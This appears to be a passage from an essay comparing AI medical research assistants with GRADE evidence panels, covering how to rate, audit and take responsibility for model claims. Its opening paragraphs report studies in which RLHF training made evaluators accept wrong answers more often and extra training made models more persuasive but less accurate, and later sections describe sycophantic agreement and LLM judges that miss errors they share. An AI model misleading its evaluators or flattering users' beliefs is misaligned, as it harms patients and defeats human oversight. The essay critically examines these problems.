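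*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged whether a model's answers were correct, before and after the model's RLHF training. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on a question-answering task and from 31.3% to 45.7% on a programming task. The model had not improved at either task, but the evaluators had become more likely to accept its wrong answers, often with complete confidence.

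The study is old for this field, and developers have changed their methods since. It also found that a model trained with a more accurate reward misled people far less often when it was wrong, which suggests that the problem lies in the reward rather than in training itself.

In a larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested persuasion by having 19 models discuss political issues with 76,977 people, then checked 466,769 of the models' claims. Further training made the models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions up to 27%. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also made the claims less accurate. The models persuaded people largely by supplying a lot of information quickly. That is worrying for anyone who judges an answer by its detail, as some participants did in Warren and colleagues' experiment.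 However, the size of the effect may not carry over to medical assistants, since few are trained for political persuasion.

Cicek and colleagues may have found a milder form of the same problem. Their model was right on only 16.4% of the hypotheses that the original research had not supported, because it usually answered "true". This tendency to agree could come from training on approval, but it could also come from the literature, where most published hypotheses are supported. The study's figures imply that at least 76% of its hypotheses had been supported, so answering "true" every time would have been nearly as accurate as the model.

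The closest parallel in medicine is the influence of companies that sponsor trials. A sponsor can choose a weak comparison, stop looking for harms too soon, or leave a bad result unpublished, as happened with many antidepressant trials. In both cases, a source with an interest in a favourable verdict shapes what the appraisers see. But a sponsor has only a few opportunities to do this in each trial, and it can't prevent a patient's relapse by persuasion. Approval can affect every sentence a model writes, including its account of the evidence's weaknesses.

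The direction of the bias is also harder to predict. A panel knows that a drug's maker wants the drug to look good, and can read the results with that in mind. A model trained on people's approval may lean towards whatever the person asking seems to believe, so two doctors with opposite hunches could each get an answer that supports theirs.

Medicine's safeguards against sponsorship bias include trial registers and declarations of interest, which let outsiders see what a company might have hidden. In a similar declaration for a model, the developer would state what it rewarded during training and whether the model's accuracy rose along with users' approval. If users liked each new version more but it was no more accurate, a hospital would have good reason to treat the model's explanations as biased evidence.

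Doctors can also test whether the assistant agrees with whatever they ask it to confirm. A doctor could ask it to confirm that the drug lowers relapse, then, in a new conversation, ask it to confirm that the drug makes no difference. If it agrees both times, neither answer is useful. Better still, she can ignore the explanation and take only the claim and its sources, then rate the sources as a panel would, because a well-written explanation doesn't make a 30-patient trial stronger evidence.

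### More claims than a panel can rate

A GRADE panel may spend months on one question, and it attaches its members' names and reasons to the result. This works only when there are few enough questions for people to handle. If a hospital's doctors asked the research assistant 10,000 questions a month, no panel could rate every answer, and most would concern matters too minor to justify it.

The hospital could instead rate classes of claims in advance. A committee would decide how far to trust each class, and a doctor would look up a claim's class rather than assess the claim from scratch. An invented scheme for the research assistant might look like this.

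| Class of claim | What the hospital does in advance | What a doctor may do with one claim |
|---|---|---|
| Figure taken from a linked trial | Makes the trial easy to open | Use it after finding it in the trial |
| Dose calculation | Has an ordinary program repeat the sum | Use it if the results match and the inputs are right |
| Effect of a common drug, with sources | Has pharmacists mark a random sample | Discuss the drug, then read the sources before prescribing |
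| Effect of a rare drug | The same, and finds a poor record | Start a literature search |
| Warning of a fatal interaction | Records how often earlier warnings held up | Use an equally good alternative and tell a pharmacist |
| Assurance that a combination is safe | Can't test enough cases | Check it elsewhere first |

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2025) proposes a more elaborate version for areas such as medicine and lending. Software would reduce each exchange between an expert and a model to eight fields, including the task, the conclusion, the reasons, the potential harm and whether the expert overruled the model. It would separately score how well the evidence supports the reasons and how well the conclusion fits the institution's policy. An institution could then learn, for instance, that a certain kind of cancer recommendation usually conflicts with its policy. Tempest-Walters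 compares this with the early research on smoking, which justified action decades before anyone understood how tobacco causes cancer.

Using two scores resembles the way GRADE separates evidence from advice. In a small trial, the scores differed for 51% of outputs. But the proposal is a plan for research, and nobody has yet shown that low scores predict harm to patients or borrowers.

A more basic limit of rating by class is that it measures how often errors occur without finding them. If 1% of the month's 10,000 answers are wrong, a pharmacist who checks 300 at random should find about three of the 100 errors. That is enough to conclude that the error rate is probably below 3%, but the other 97 or so errors have already reached doctors. Class ratings therefore suit decisions that a doctor can reverse, but are a poor basis for stopping an anticoagulant. A class can also be too broad, which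 is why the table separates rare drugs from common ones.

Volume also matters because one model may serve thousands of hospitals. A doctor with a mistaken belief harms some of her own patients, and a colleague may well correct her. If both consult the same model, a patient who asks for a second opinion may get the same mistaken answer. Kim and colleagues simulated a comparable problem in hiring, in which each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants that its language model ranked highest. If 20 employers ranked people at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so the difference is not all due to error, but those whom the models misjudged were rejected by every employer.

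### Who answers for a claim

A panel's members can defend their advice in public, correct it and lose their reputations over it. Somebody else has to answer for what a model produces, because it can't compensate a patient or lose a licence. For example, according to Cicek and colleagues, the consulting firm Deloitte refunded more than 20% of a contract to the Australian government because the firm's report contained an invented quotation and references to papers that don't exist.

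Holding the last person in the chain responsible is simple, but it works only if that person can do the checking. A doctor who has to approve 200 AI-written summaries in a seven-hour shift has about two minutes for each. A patient would know from her signature whom to sue, but would learn very little about whether the summary is right. It would be fairer to make the committee answer for the class ratings, the developer for the accuracy of its published tests, and the doctor for using a claim in a way that its class doesn't allow. If the committee can't find anyone willing to sign for a class, it has a good reason to keep that class out of clinical decisions.

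### One model grading another

The obvious way to handle the volume is to have a second model grade every answer. Tempest-Walters's scheme does this, though Tempest-Walters acknowledges that it is circular because one system that nobody can inspect judges another. Written scoring rules and reference documents reduce the problem. In a small trial of the scheme, the judge gave the same scores on two runs, but a judge can repeat its own mistakes, as with ChatGPT and the 719 hypotheses.

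When one model judges another's answers, its mistakes matter most if the other model shares them. Kim and colleagues used the best model from each company to mark the other models' answers. A judge marks a wrong answer as right if it would have given the same answer, so each judge overstated the accuracy of weaker models, especially those from its own company. Each judge also understated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were wrong.

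Statistical corrections don't reliably fix such grades. One standard method estimates a judge's error rate from repeated ratings, without human marking. Zhang and Martinez tried it in 42 settings, and it understated the judge's total error rate in every one because it assumed the repeats were independent. A version that allowed for correlation did much better but still struggled when the judge accepted wrong answers almost as often as right ones.

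A small amount of human marking fixes most of this. Suppose the assistant gets 100 of 1,000 answers wrong. The judge flags 50 answers, of which 40 are wrong, and passes the other 950, including 60 that are wrong because both models make the same mistake. Relying on the judge alone would give an error rate of 5%. If a pharmacist marks all 50 flagged answers and a random 200 of the passed ones, she should find 40 errors in the first group and about 13 in the second. Scaling the 13 up to all 950 passed answers gives roughly 62 hidden errors, for a total of 102 and an error rate of about 10%.

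That correction applies only to this judge, this assistant and this kind of question. Kim and colleagues recommend checking every pairing of judge and model against known answers, and the hospital would have to repeat the check whenever the judge or the assistant changed. With the judge, the pharmacist still reads only 250 answers instead of 1,000. She can also use it to find the answers most likely to be wrong, which she couldn't do with a random sample.
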